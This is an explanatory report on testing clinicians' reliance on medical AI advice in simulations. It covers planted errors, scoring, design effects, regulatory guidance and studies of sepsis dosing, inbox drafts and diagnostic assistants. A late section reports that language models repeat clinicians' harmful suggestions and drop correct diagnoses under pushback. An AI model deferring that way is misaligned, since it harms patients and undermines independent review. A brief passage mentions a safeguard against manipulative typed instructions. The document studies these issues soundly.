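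Each case needs a reference standard, and for some decisions none exists. Nobody knows the best dose of fluids or noradrenaline for an individual patient with sepsis, so Festor and colleagues could not mark doses as right or wrong. They classed a recommendation as unsafe only if it was an extreme overdose or underdose, and had specialists who were not taking part check that the scenarios and recommendations were credible. They acknowledge that extreme errors are easier to spot, so the doctors may have stopped unsafe advice more often than they would in practice. If a reference standard is wrong, a clinician who sensibly rejects advice that matches it is marked down for under-reliance.

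In the control condition, clinicians should use whatever they would use without the AI tool. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, tested software that listens as staff hand over a patient from the operating room to intensive care, then fills in a checklist and lists what nobody mentioned. Ten pairs of medical students and first-year residents each did one simulated handover with the software and one with the hospital's paper checklist. If the comparison had been with no checklist, the software's measured effect would have included the benefits of having any checklist.

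Festor and colleagues used each doctor's first answer as the control. This is efficient because it removes differences in skill between groups, but people sometimes change their minds just because they are asked to reconsider. Researchers can separate that effect from the effect of the advice by asking another group to reconsider without seeing any advice.

### When clinicians see the advice, and how often it is wrong

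Researchers must also choose whether clinicians make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice or see the advice from the start. Collecting an initial decision lets researchers measure how much the advice changed each clinician's decision, but it can also reduce reliance on wrong advice, as in the experiment that Karraz and Shahin cite. If the software will show its advice as soon as a scan opens in the hospital, a test that collects an initial decision could make over-reliance look rarer than it will be. The test should use the same order as the hospital, unless its purpose is to compare the two orders.

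A test also needs enough wrong advice to score how clinicians respond to it. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, twenty clinicians who read 60 cases each would see only 24 errors between them. Festor and colleagues invented all of their AI's recommendations, so they could give each doctor four safe and two unsafe ones. The order was partly random, but the first was always safe, to establish some trust.

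Planting so many errors may make participants suspicious. A doctor who has just seen one absurd dose will examine the next one carefully, and hospital staff would soon stop using a real tool that was dangerous a third of the time. Researchers can reduce the problem by mixing the errors into a longer series of correct advice, though this lengthens the session. They can also analyze the first planted error separately, since it comes before the participant has any reason for suspicion.

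Planted errors should also resemble the mistakes that the model and its users actually make. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, runs a program called the AI Airlock to study with companies how existing rules apply to medical AI. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the work of one company, Tortus AI, whose software turns recorded consultations into clinical notes. Tortus built a safeguard against typed instructions that would push the software beyond its intended purpose. The safeguard worked well in tests full of such instructions, but it had no significant effect when tested on records of real use, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate the software. A simulated test that plants only extreme overdoses could likewise show only that doctors catch errors the model rarely makes. The test should include subtle errors and, for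 a detection tool, cases in which the model fails to flag a disease that is present.

### Washout, instructions and debriefing

Clinicians who read the same cases with and without the model may remember the model's answer and use it in the unaided reading. Researchers usually separate the two readings with a washout period long enough for memories to fade, such as the two weeks or more in the chest X-ray experiment. Clinicians can remember striking cases for longer, so researchers also have half of them start with the AI and half without it. Jalilian and colleagues avoided repeating cases by writing two scenarios. They randomly assigned and balanced both the scenarios and the order of the conditions, so that neither an easier scenario nor practice would favor the software.

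Participants' trust in the tool depends partly on what researchers tell them about it. Festor and colleagues told the doctors that the AI had succeeded in several tests on past data but had not yet been tested prospectively. No AI existed, but the description was believable for a new hospital tool. If the instructions had said that some advice would be wrong, the test would have measured how well doctors search for errors they know are there. Praising the tool could have made doctors less likely to look for errors.

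Training should match what staff will receive in practice. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on testing devices with their users, advises waiting between training and testing because people forget what they have learned. A lunch break is sometimes enough, but some devices need a gap of a day or more. The guidance also rules out asking participants to think aloud during a final test, because nobody does that in normal use. Researchers can ask for this in earlier tests to find out what confuses people.

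During the session, the software should record the case, the model version, the advice it displayed, and each decision and its time. It can also log which images or results the clinician opened, which helps researchers distinguish clinicians who checked the advice from those who guessed. Researchers tend to lose more data when they use more elaborate measurements. Festor and colleagues asked 38 doctors to wear eye-tracking glasses but obtained usable recordings from only 19. They report no evidence that the missing recordings biased the sample, but only six of the 19 doctors with usable recordings were senior, compared with about 15 of the other 19. Their findings about where doctors looked therefore apply mainly to junior doctors.

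After the last case, researchers explain any deception and ask participants why they decided as they did. Festor and colleagues revealed that the recommendations were invented so that the experience would not affect the doctors' views of real AI tools. Without this step, a doctor could return to work distrusting a good product or trusting a bad one. The timing also matters, because a participant who learns about the planted errors may mention them to colleagues who have yet to take part, which can spoil the later sessions.

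### Scoring the decisions

Two rates describe how clinicians respond to advice:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice shown

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice shown

Researchers need to measure both how often clinicians accept unsafe recommendations and how often they reject safe ones, because a clinician who rejects everything gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second. The doctors in the sepsis study said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Not all of the 29% is under-reliance, because a dose can be safe without being the one a good doctor would choose.

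The first rate can also include mistakes that people would have made without the AI. For example, a model might wrongly report "no tumor" on 100 scans, and radiologists might agree with it on 30. If they had already missed the tumor on 18 of those 30 scans before seeing the model's output, the advice changed only 12 correct answers into wrong ones, or 15% of the 82 answers that were correct at first. When a test collects no initial answers, researchers can compare the error rate with that of clinicians who read the same scans without the model.

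Researchers also have to define what counts as accepting the advice. A doctor who thinks a dose is slightly too high disagrees with the advice but might not consider it dangerous. Festor and colleagues therefore asked doctors how far they agreed with each recommendation and, separately, whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They also recorded requests for a senior opinion. Assuming the senior colleague would have stopped the unsafe advice in those cases raised the share stopped from 83% to 92%.

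Decision time runs from opening the case to the final answer. A few very slow readings can distort the average, so the median is often more informative. A test in which clinicians answer before and after seeing the tool's advice cannot show whether the tool saves time, because they already know the case when the advice appears. Researchers need separate readings with and without the tool to measure time saved.

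#### How far the advice moved the answer

For doses, probabilities and other numerical answers, acceptance is a matter of degree. Festor and colleagues used a standard formula:

influence of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

A value of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Here are some invented examples for noradrenaline, in micrograms per kilogram per minute:

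| Initial dose | Advice | Final dose | Influence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | The doctor moved a quarter of the way |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.10 | The doctor moved away from the advice |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.21 | The influence is small, but the dose is two and a half times as high |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.00 | A tiny gap makes a small change look enormous |
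| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Undefined | The advice equals the initial dose |

In the last row, the formula divides by zero. Recording this as 0 or 1 would be wrong because nobody can tell whether the doctor ignored the advice or followed it. The advice may still have had an effect, such as making the doctor more confident, so it helps to ask about confidence before and after, as Festor and colleagues did on a ten-point scale. If such cases are left out, the average describes only cases of disagreement. Researchers should report how many cases they left out, and decide before the test how small a gap is too small to use.

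The formula doesn't measure whether the advice was good, and a dangerous recommendation can do damage even when its measured influence is small, as in the third row. In the sepsis study, the safety of a recommendation strongly affected whether doctors would stop it but had no significant effect on its measured influence. Reporting influence alone would be misleading in a safety test, so the change in the actual dose should be reported with it.

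### Why 80 decisions are not 80 independent observations

Suppose 20 clinicians each judge four planted errors and catch 60% of them. Researchers learn less from these 80 answers than they would from 80 clinicians answering once each, because a person's first three answers help predict the fourth. A careful clinician will probably catch all four errors, and a trusting one may miss all four.

The correlation between two decisions by the same clinician is called ρ (rho). If each decision has variance σ², the average of *m* decisions by one clinician has variance

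[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *m*² = (σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The first term in the bracket on the left comes from the *m* separate decisions, and the second from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of them. With independent decisions the result would be σ² ÷ *m*. The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect, and dividing the number of decisions by it gives the effective sample size. With four errors per clinician it is 1 + 3ρ:

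| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 80 | ±11 points |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 32 | ±17 points |
| 1 | 4.0 | 20 | ±21 points |

The 80 decisions count as 80 independent observations only if clinicians do not differ in how well they catch errors, and as 20 if each clinician always does the same thing. Having more clinicians judge fewer errors each would increase the effective sample, although recruiting more clinicians is harder. With ρ at 0.2, for example, 40 clinicians who judge two errors each provide an effective sample of 67.

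Festor and colleagues pooled their trials and compared percentages with a test that assumes independence. This assumption has little effect on the results for unsafe advice because each doctor saw only two unsafe recommendations. If the correlation between a doctor's two responses were 0.3, the standard error of the 83% figure would rise from 4.3 to 4.9 percentage points. The evidence for a difference between safe and unsafe advice may even be stronger than it appears, because every doctor saw both kinds and the pooled test ignores that pairing. Jalilian and colleagues judged clustering minimal and analyzed the 20 participants as individuals, although they had worked in pairs. If partners' ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample would be about 13 people.

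#### Cases are a sample too

The design effect above accounts for differences between clinicians but not between cases. If all 20 clinicians judge the same four errors and one happens to be obvious, the catch rate will be too high for everyone, and recruiting 2,000 clinicians would not fix this. The hospital wants to know how its own staff will respond to future patients, but the test includes neither group.

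Multi-reader, multi-case analysis, the standard approach in reader studies, treats both the clinicians and the cases as samples from larger groups. Suppose *R* clinicians each read the same *C* cases with and without the model. The variance of the average benefit is then approximately

(variance between clinicians ÷ *R*) + (variance between cases ÷ *C*) + (remaining variance ÷ *RC*).

The variances between clinicians and between cases reflect how much the model's benefit differs from one clinician or case to the next. The remaining variance comes from everything else, such as one radiologist's lapse of attention on one scan.

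In a hypothetical study, 10 radiologists each read the same 100 scans with and without the model, and accuracy is 4 percentage points higher with it. The standard deviation of this benefit is 5 points between radiologists, 20 between scans and 40 for the remaining variation. The variance of the average benefit is therefore 25/10 + 400/100 + 1,600/1,000 = 8.1, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 9.6, so the model might not help at all. An analyst who treated the 1,000 pairs of readings as independent would get a standard error of 1.4 and an interval from 1.2 to 6.8, and would conclude that the model clearly helps.

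The formula also helps with planning. With only 10 radiologists, ten times as many scans would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points, but no number of scans could bring it below 1.6.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's guidance covers medical devices in general. It recommends "human factors validation", a final test of whether the intended users can operate the finished product without errors that could cause serious harm. Manufacturers usually run this test in simulated use. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a revision released on August 3, 2026 updated definitions and removed a sample report but left testing expectations essentially the same. The recommendations are not legally binding, and a manufacturer can propose another method.

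Under the 2016 text, a test should include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that affect how they use it. A tool for both radiologists and emergency doctors would probably need 30 people. Participants should normally live in the United States and should not work for the manufacturer. They must perform every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The simulation should include dim light, alarms, distractions or multitasking if these could affect use.

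Fifteen people are enough to discover common problems but not to measure how often they occur. If 10% of users make a certain error, there is a 79% chance that it will appear at least once in a test with 15 participants. For an error that 5% make, the chance is 54%. If none of the 15 makes the error, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The FDA is mainly looking for interface faults that the manufacturer can remove, and 15 participants is a reasonable number for that purpose, but it is far too small to establish that clinicians catch 90% of a model's mistakes.

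Manufacturers identify the critical tasks through their own risk analysis. Whether a test of an AI product includes wrong advice therefore depends largely on whether the manufacturer counts rejecting it as a critical task.

Since August 1, 2026, separate guidance has divided applications into three categories by how much human factors evidence the FDA wants. In the FDA's public briefing on this policy, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff said that the first category needs only a conclusion and a short summary, the second a detailed explanation of why no new test results are necessary, and the third a full report with a validation test. One of their examples for the first category is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, whose detection algorithm the company has improved without changing the interface,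 users or labeling.

A new algorithm can affect human factors even if the screens and buttons stay the same, because it can miss different lesions and clinicians may become less watchful as it improves. A company could therefore change which errors doctors have to catch without sending the FDA a new test of whether they catch them. The staff stressed that the categories determine only what a company submits. The company is still responsible for deciding which tests to run.

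### Simulated testing in the UK's AI Airlock

The Airlock's "simulation environment" consists of roundtable workshops where regulators, clinicians, patients' representatives, companies and other experts discuss scenarios, rather than tests with clinicians. The program held three of these workshops in its second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026. The "real-world" testing in that phase used past or synthetic data, and the products were not used in decisions about care. The companies themselves ran all of the phase's virtual and real-world tests and analyzed the results, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

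Workshop participants expected clinicians to review output less carefully once a product had proved reliable, and considered review time and the amount of editing as possible warning signs. Researchers could log both in a simulated test, though a short review may also mean that the output was easy to check.

The first phase came closer to a test in a simulated clinical workflow. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a study by Newton's Tree, which makes a dashboard for monitoring AI in hospitals. Four people in Leeds and four in Glasgow read past chest X-rays with AI software, and the two sites had a similar mix of cases. In interim results, readers' agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds.

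The MHRA's summary calls the Glasgow pattern over-reliance and lists fatigue, time pressure and inexperience among the causes, but the study design does not justify that much confidence. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions took place at night or early in the morning. In Leeds, three of the four readers had more than ten years of experience, and all four worked ordinary daytime hours. The effects of experience and working hours therefore cannot be separated, and with four readers per site, one person could have produced the trend, as the report acknowledges. Rising agreement could also mean that the trainees were learning when the AI was right. To distinguish learning from over-reliance, the researchers would have to score agreement separately for correct and incorrect advice.

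## What clinicians do with right and wrong AI advice in simulated tests

Clinicians catch most of the dangerous AI advice in some simulated tests and miss most of it in others. In the sepsis simulation by Festor and colleagues, intensive care doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. In a mock inbox, primary care physicians failed to correct about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Both groups were practicing doctors, so the difference probably has more to do with the kinds of error and how the researchers asked for a response than with who was tested.

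### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care ward

The 38 doctors in the sepsis study saw 76 unsafe recommendations and 152 safe ones. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose sepsis came from infected, leaking heart valves. The doctors would have stopped 63 of the unsafe recommendations, and they asked for a senior opinion on seven more. The remaining six unsafe doses would have reached the patient unchallenged.

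The study's abstract says doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice, but only the first figure counts requests for senior help as rejections. Doctors also asked for senior help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice is at least 36%. They still distinguished safe from unsafe advice well, but less sharply than the abstract suggests.

Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations themselves, compared with 83% for seniors. When requests for help were also counted, the figures were 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Neither difference was statistically significant. How safely juniors use such a tool may therefore depend on having someone to ask. Festor and colleagues suggest that hospitals might let junior doctors use some tools only when senior advice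 is available.

The doctors also rejected about 44 safe recommendations. Their own initial doses for the same patient varied widely, so some of these rejections probably reflect ordinary disagreement about treating sepsis more than distrust of AI.

Doctors can refuse to let an AI give a dose and still be influenced by its advice. After an unsafe recommendation, the doctors' own noradrenaline prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The larger shift was twice the typical gap between a doctor's initial dose and the group's average in the same experiment, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) calculated as 0.04 in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The doctors who moved furthest toward unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help, so a senior colleague might have corrected many of these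 prescriptions.

#### Where the doctors looked

Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, for the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking recordings were usable. The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

In unsafe cases, almost all the doctors' extra attention went to the AI's recommendation. The screen also displayed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the vital signs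 monitor more often after unsafe advice.

These results give little support to the hope, common among developers, that an explanation will help a doctor notice bad advice. But the errors were extreme, and a doctor can recognize an absurd dose without knowing which five inputs produced it. A subtler error would be a fairer test of the explanations.

Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, decided to stop an unsafe dose but let it through after the nurse's scripted objections changed their minds. These cases show that a colleague can persuade a doctor to reverse a correct decision, but two are too few to estimate how often this happens.

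### Errors in drafted replies to patients

US primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, according to Joshua Biro and Raj Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes. In 2025, Biro, Ratwani and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice errors in the AI's drafts.

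Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it to the fictitious patient. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third did not treat a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

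Between 13 and 15 physicians missed the error in each of four faulty AI drafts, epocrates reports. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. The amount of editing is therefore a poor sign of how carefully someone has checked a draft, although participants in the UK's AI Airlock workshops proposed using it that way.

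Biro and Ratwani suggest that, besides becoming less watchful, physicians may check a draft less critically when it matches their expectations, or find it harder to think of other diagnoses after reading one. These ideas come from earlier research, and the inbox study did not test them. The study also had no group that answered the messages without drafts, so it can't rule out that some physicians would have overlooked the ketoacidosis anyway.

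The same research center ran a one-day simulation of software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Physicians, each paired with a researcher playing the patient, read out scripts of 11 real consultations while two products took notes. The 44 notes contained 127 errors, and omissions were the most common type. Physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. Biro and Ratwani point out that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content. Two of the four inbox errors were also omissions, in which the drafts didn't mention the danger.

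### Why the doctors caught errors in one test and missed them in the other

| | Simulated ward | Mock inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Extreme doses of fluids or noradrenaline | A misspelled drug, outdated vaccine advice and two missed emergencies |
| Share of advice that was wrong | 33% | 22% |
| Did doctors decide before seeing the advice? | Yes | No |
| What did researchers ask them to do? | Prescribe again, then say whether they would stop the advice | Edit the draft and send it |
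| Share of errors caught | 83% | About 33% |

At least three differences between the two studies could explain the gap: how obvious the errors were, whether the doctors had already made a decision, and whether anyone asked them directly if the advice was dangerous. Because the studies differ in all three ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. Other experiments provide evidence about some of them.

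#### How obvious the errors were

The inbox results show that serious errors are not always obvious. Nearly as many physicians missed the two emergencies as missed the typing mistake. The number in a tenfold overdose stands out on a screen, but a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses contains nothing odd, so the physician has to think through the case independently to see what is wrong with it.

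The best evidence comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers questions with citations. For each of 16 questions, 46 physicians in dermatology gave an answer, looked at CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

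Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when CORA's wrong answer came with apparent evidence. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. All of them had decided first, so deciding first cannot explain the difference.

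The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random. Physicians who had already accepted the wrong answer may have rated its sources more generously. But this alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 92% to 35%, which is similar in size to the gap between the ward and the inbox.

#### Deciding first and being asked outright

Having clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, but CORA's results suggest that this offers limited protection when the error is plausible.

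In the sepsis study, doctors prescribed a second time before anyone asked whether they would stop the AI's dose, and those prescriptions had already shifted after unsafe advice. The question may therefore have prompted more caution than their prescribing showed. Nobody asks clinicians that question in an inbox, where the easiest action is to press "send".

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to vary them one at a time. They could use the same 18 messages, include both obvious and subtle errors in the drafts, have half the physicians write a few words of their own before seeing each draft, and ask half of each group whether the draft is safe to send. For now, the plausibility of the error looks like the most important factor, because it made a large difference among physicians who had all followed the same procedure.

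#### Frequent errors and time pressure

Alternatively, the ward doctors may have become suspicious because a third of the advice was dangerous. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues makes this less likely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

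After the opening cases, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, close to the rate on the simulated ward, but the radiologists usually went along with the errors. Frequent errors evidently do not make people more cautious if each one looks reasonable. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

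Having no time limit may also have helped the doctors on the ward. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure in pathology, where experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in an image before and after seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment 38 times (about 7%), and right advice corrected a wrong one 29 times. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments at the same rate under time pressure, but the experts' final estimates were further from the truth. The analysis was only descriptive, but it suggests that researchers who add a time limit should measure the size of errors as well as their number.

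### Wrong diagnoses from language models

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied over-reliance on AI among physicians who had been trained to use it. All 44 participants, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases.

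Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis.

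These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because half of the cases in the error group had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it. No group worked without AI, so it is also unclear whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

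Experience with a faulty AI may not be enough for clinicians to notice its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. After each treatment, the physicians saw how the patient responded. These responses showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

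#### Mistakes that doctors and AI share

A doctor can give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having followed its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens by chance or for shared reasons. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by language models using difficult written cases. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the physician did not see its suggestions.

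When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%) where the physician could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. At the second rate, perhaps two-thirds of the 29 matches would have happened without the advice, probably because difficult cases mislead doctors and models in similar ways. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the adjusted effect of seeing the suggestion runs from 3 percentage points fewer matches to 37 more.

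Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, after adjustment, but consultations with it took 11% longer. The comparison favored the assistant because physicians without it could not look anything up. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The benefit seemed to come from the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, while it fell by 8 points in the easiest. The true pattern is probably less extreme, because the researchers defined a hard case as one in which the unassisted physicians did badly. Some of those physicians will have done badly by chance, and any second group would then look better by comparison.

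Qazi et al. and Cusacovich et al. both tested assistants based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Later models make fewer mistakes, so clinicians who use them will see wrong advice less often. But they may not catch a larger share of it, and may well catch a smaller share if the remaining errors are more plausible.

### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Hospitals can choose whether clinicians or AI give their opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients.

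In one group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI, read its analysis and then answered. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI produced its own analysis, summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis. The physicians could then revise their answers.

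| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with AI than without it in both orders. The three-point difference between the orders was not significant, but the study was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

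That result does not settle whether the AI should go first. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so an order that pulls them toward its answers will usually raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not tell which order protects better when the AI is wrong. The 75% score without AI came from the first answers of physicians who later consulted it, so part of their improvement to 82% could come from having a second look at the case.

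Physicians answered before consulting the AI, so the researchers could see harm as well as benefit. After physicians consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%).

#### The clinician can mislead the AI

The experiment also found that the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses, even though the designers had told it to analyze each case independently if it had seen the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the AI did. Physicians who went first therefore often did not get an independent second opinion.

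*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found the same weakness in the models themselves. When a clinician's reasoning was wrong, models did worse than they did alone and often repeated harmful next steps the clinician had suggested. Some readily dropped a correct diagnosis when the clinician argued against it. Giving the models more time to reason reduced the effect of misleading input.

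A developer can avoid much of this by having the software run the AI's analysis before it receives the physician's answer, then hide the result until the physician has committed to an answer. Neither opinion would then influence the other, and the hospital would still have a record of what the physician thought.

### Physicians who oversee an AI's consultations

In the tests described so far, the clinician was responsible for the case and the AI advised. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews the patient and drafts the documents for a physician to review. It conducts the interview by text and must not give a diagnosis or any personal medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later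 reviews and edits these drafts with the full transcript at hand, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing which interviewer had written them. The researchers told these reviewers to act as though they were responsible for what happened to the patient. Independent physicians rated both the original and edited notes.

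The overseeing physicians sent g-AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios. The independent raters judged the overall result good more often for g-AMIE than for either human group. But the physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When the early-career physicians had written the note, edits improved the diagnoses in 12.

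The overseers may have spoiled good work in some scenarios, but there are other possible reasons why raters marked their edits down. Vedadi and colleagues note that the overseers sometimes edited for clarity to the patient or for billing, while the raters may have had other purposes in mind. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by removing its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater could reasonably mark the shorter version down. The raters also thought that in most cases the overseers had not edited the notes appropriately, so the final check could be improved.

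The overseers were much better at removing invented facts. g-AMIE's notes contained these errors about as often as the human interviewers' notes did, and the researchers found that the overseers consistently corrected them. In the inbox study, by contrast, physicians reviewing AI-written text missed most of the errors. One likely reason for the difference is that a false statement about what a patient said conflicts with the transcript on the same screen, whereas a missed emergency doesn't conflict with anything on the page. The overseers had also been told to act as the responsible physician, but the researchers did not test whether that instruction made a difference.

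Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The reviews were still demanding, and in interviews the physicians complained that they could not contact the patient directly and had too few ways to escalate care. The comparison with human interviewers is less informative because none of the interviewers had trained to take a history without giving advice, which is an unusual way for a physician to work. The researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

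### Faults that simulated tests find well

Simulated tests are especially good at revealing when clinicians miss AI errors, because researchers can plant as many errors as they need. Without planted errors, evidence builds up slowly if the model is accurate. In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings with AI. Pathologists replaced a correct answer with the model's wrong one in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. A developer needs the 0.2% figure to estimate total harm and the 10% figure to judge how well clinicians protect patients from the model's mistakes.

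Researchers also have to watch clinicians work to find out whether they use the AI's explanations. In the sepsis simulation, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Statements about trust can be just as misleading. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

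Some explanations may work better than those in the sepsis study. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that verifiable explanations encourage readers to check the evidence in a chest X-ray. A developer can compare explanation designs in a simulation before choosing one.

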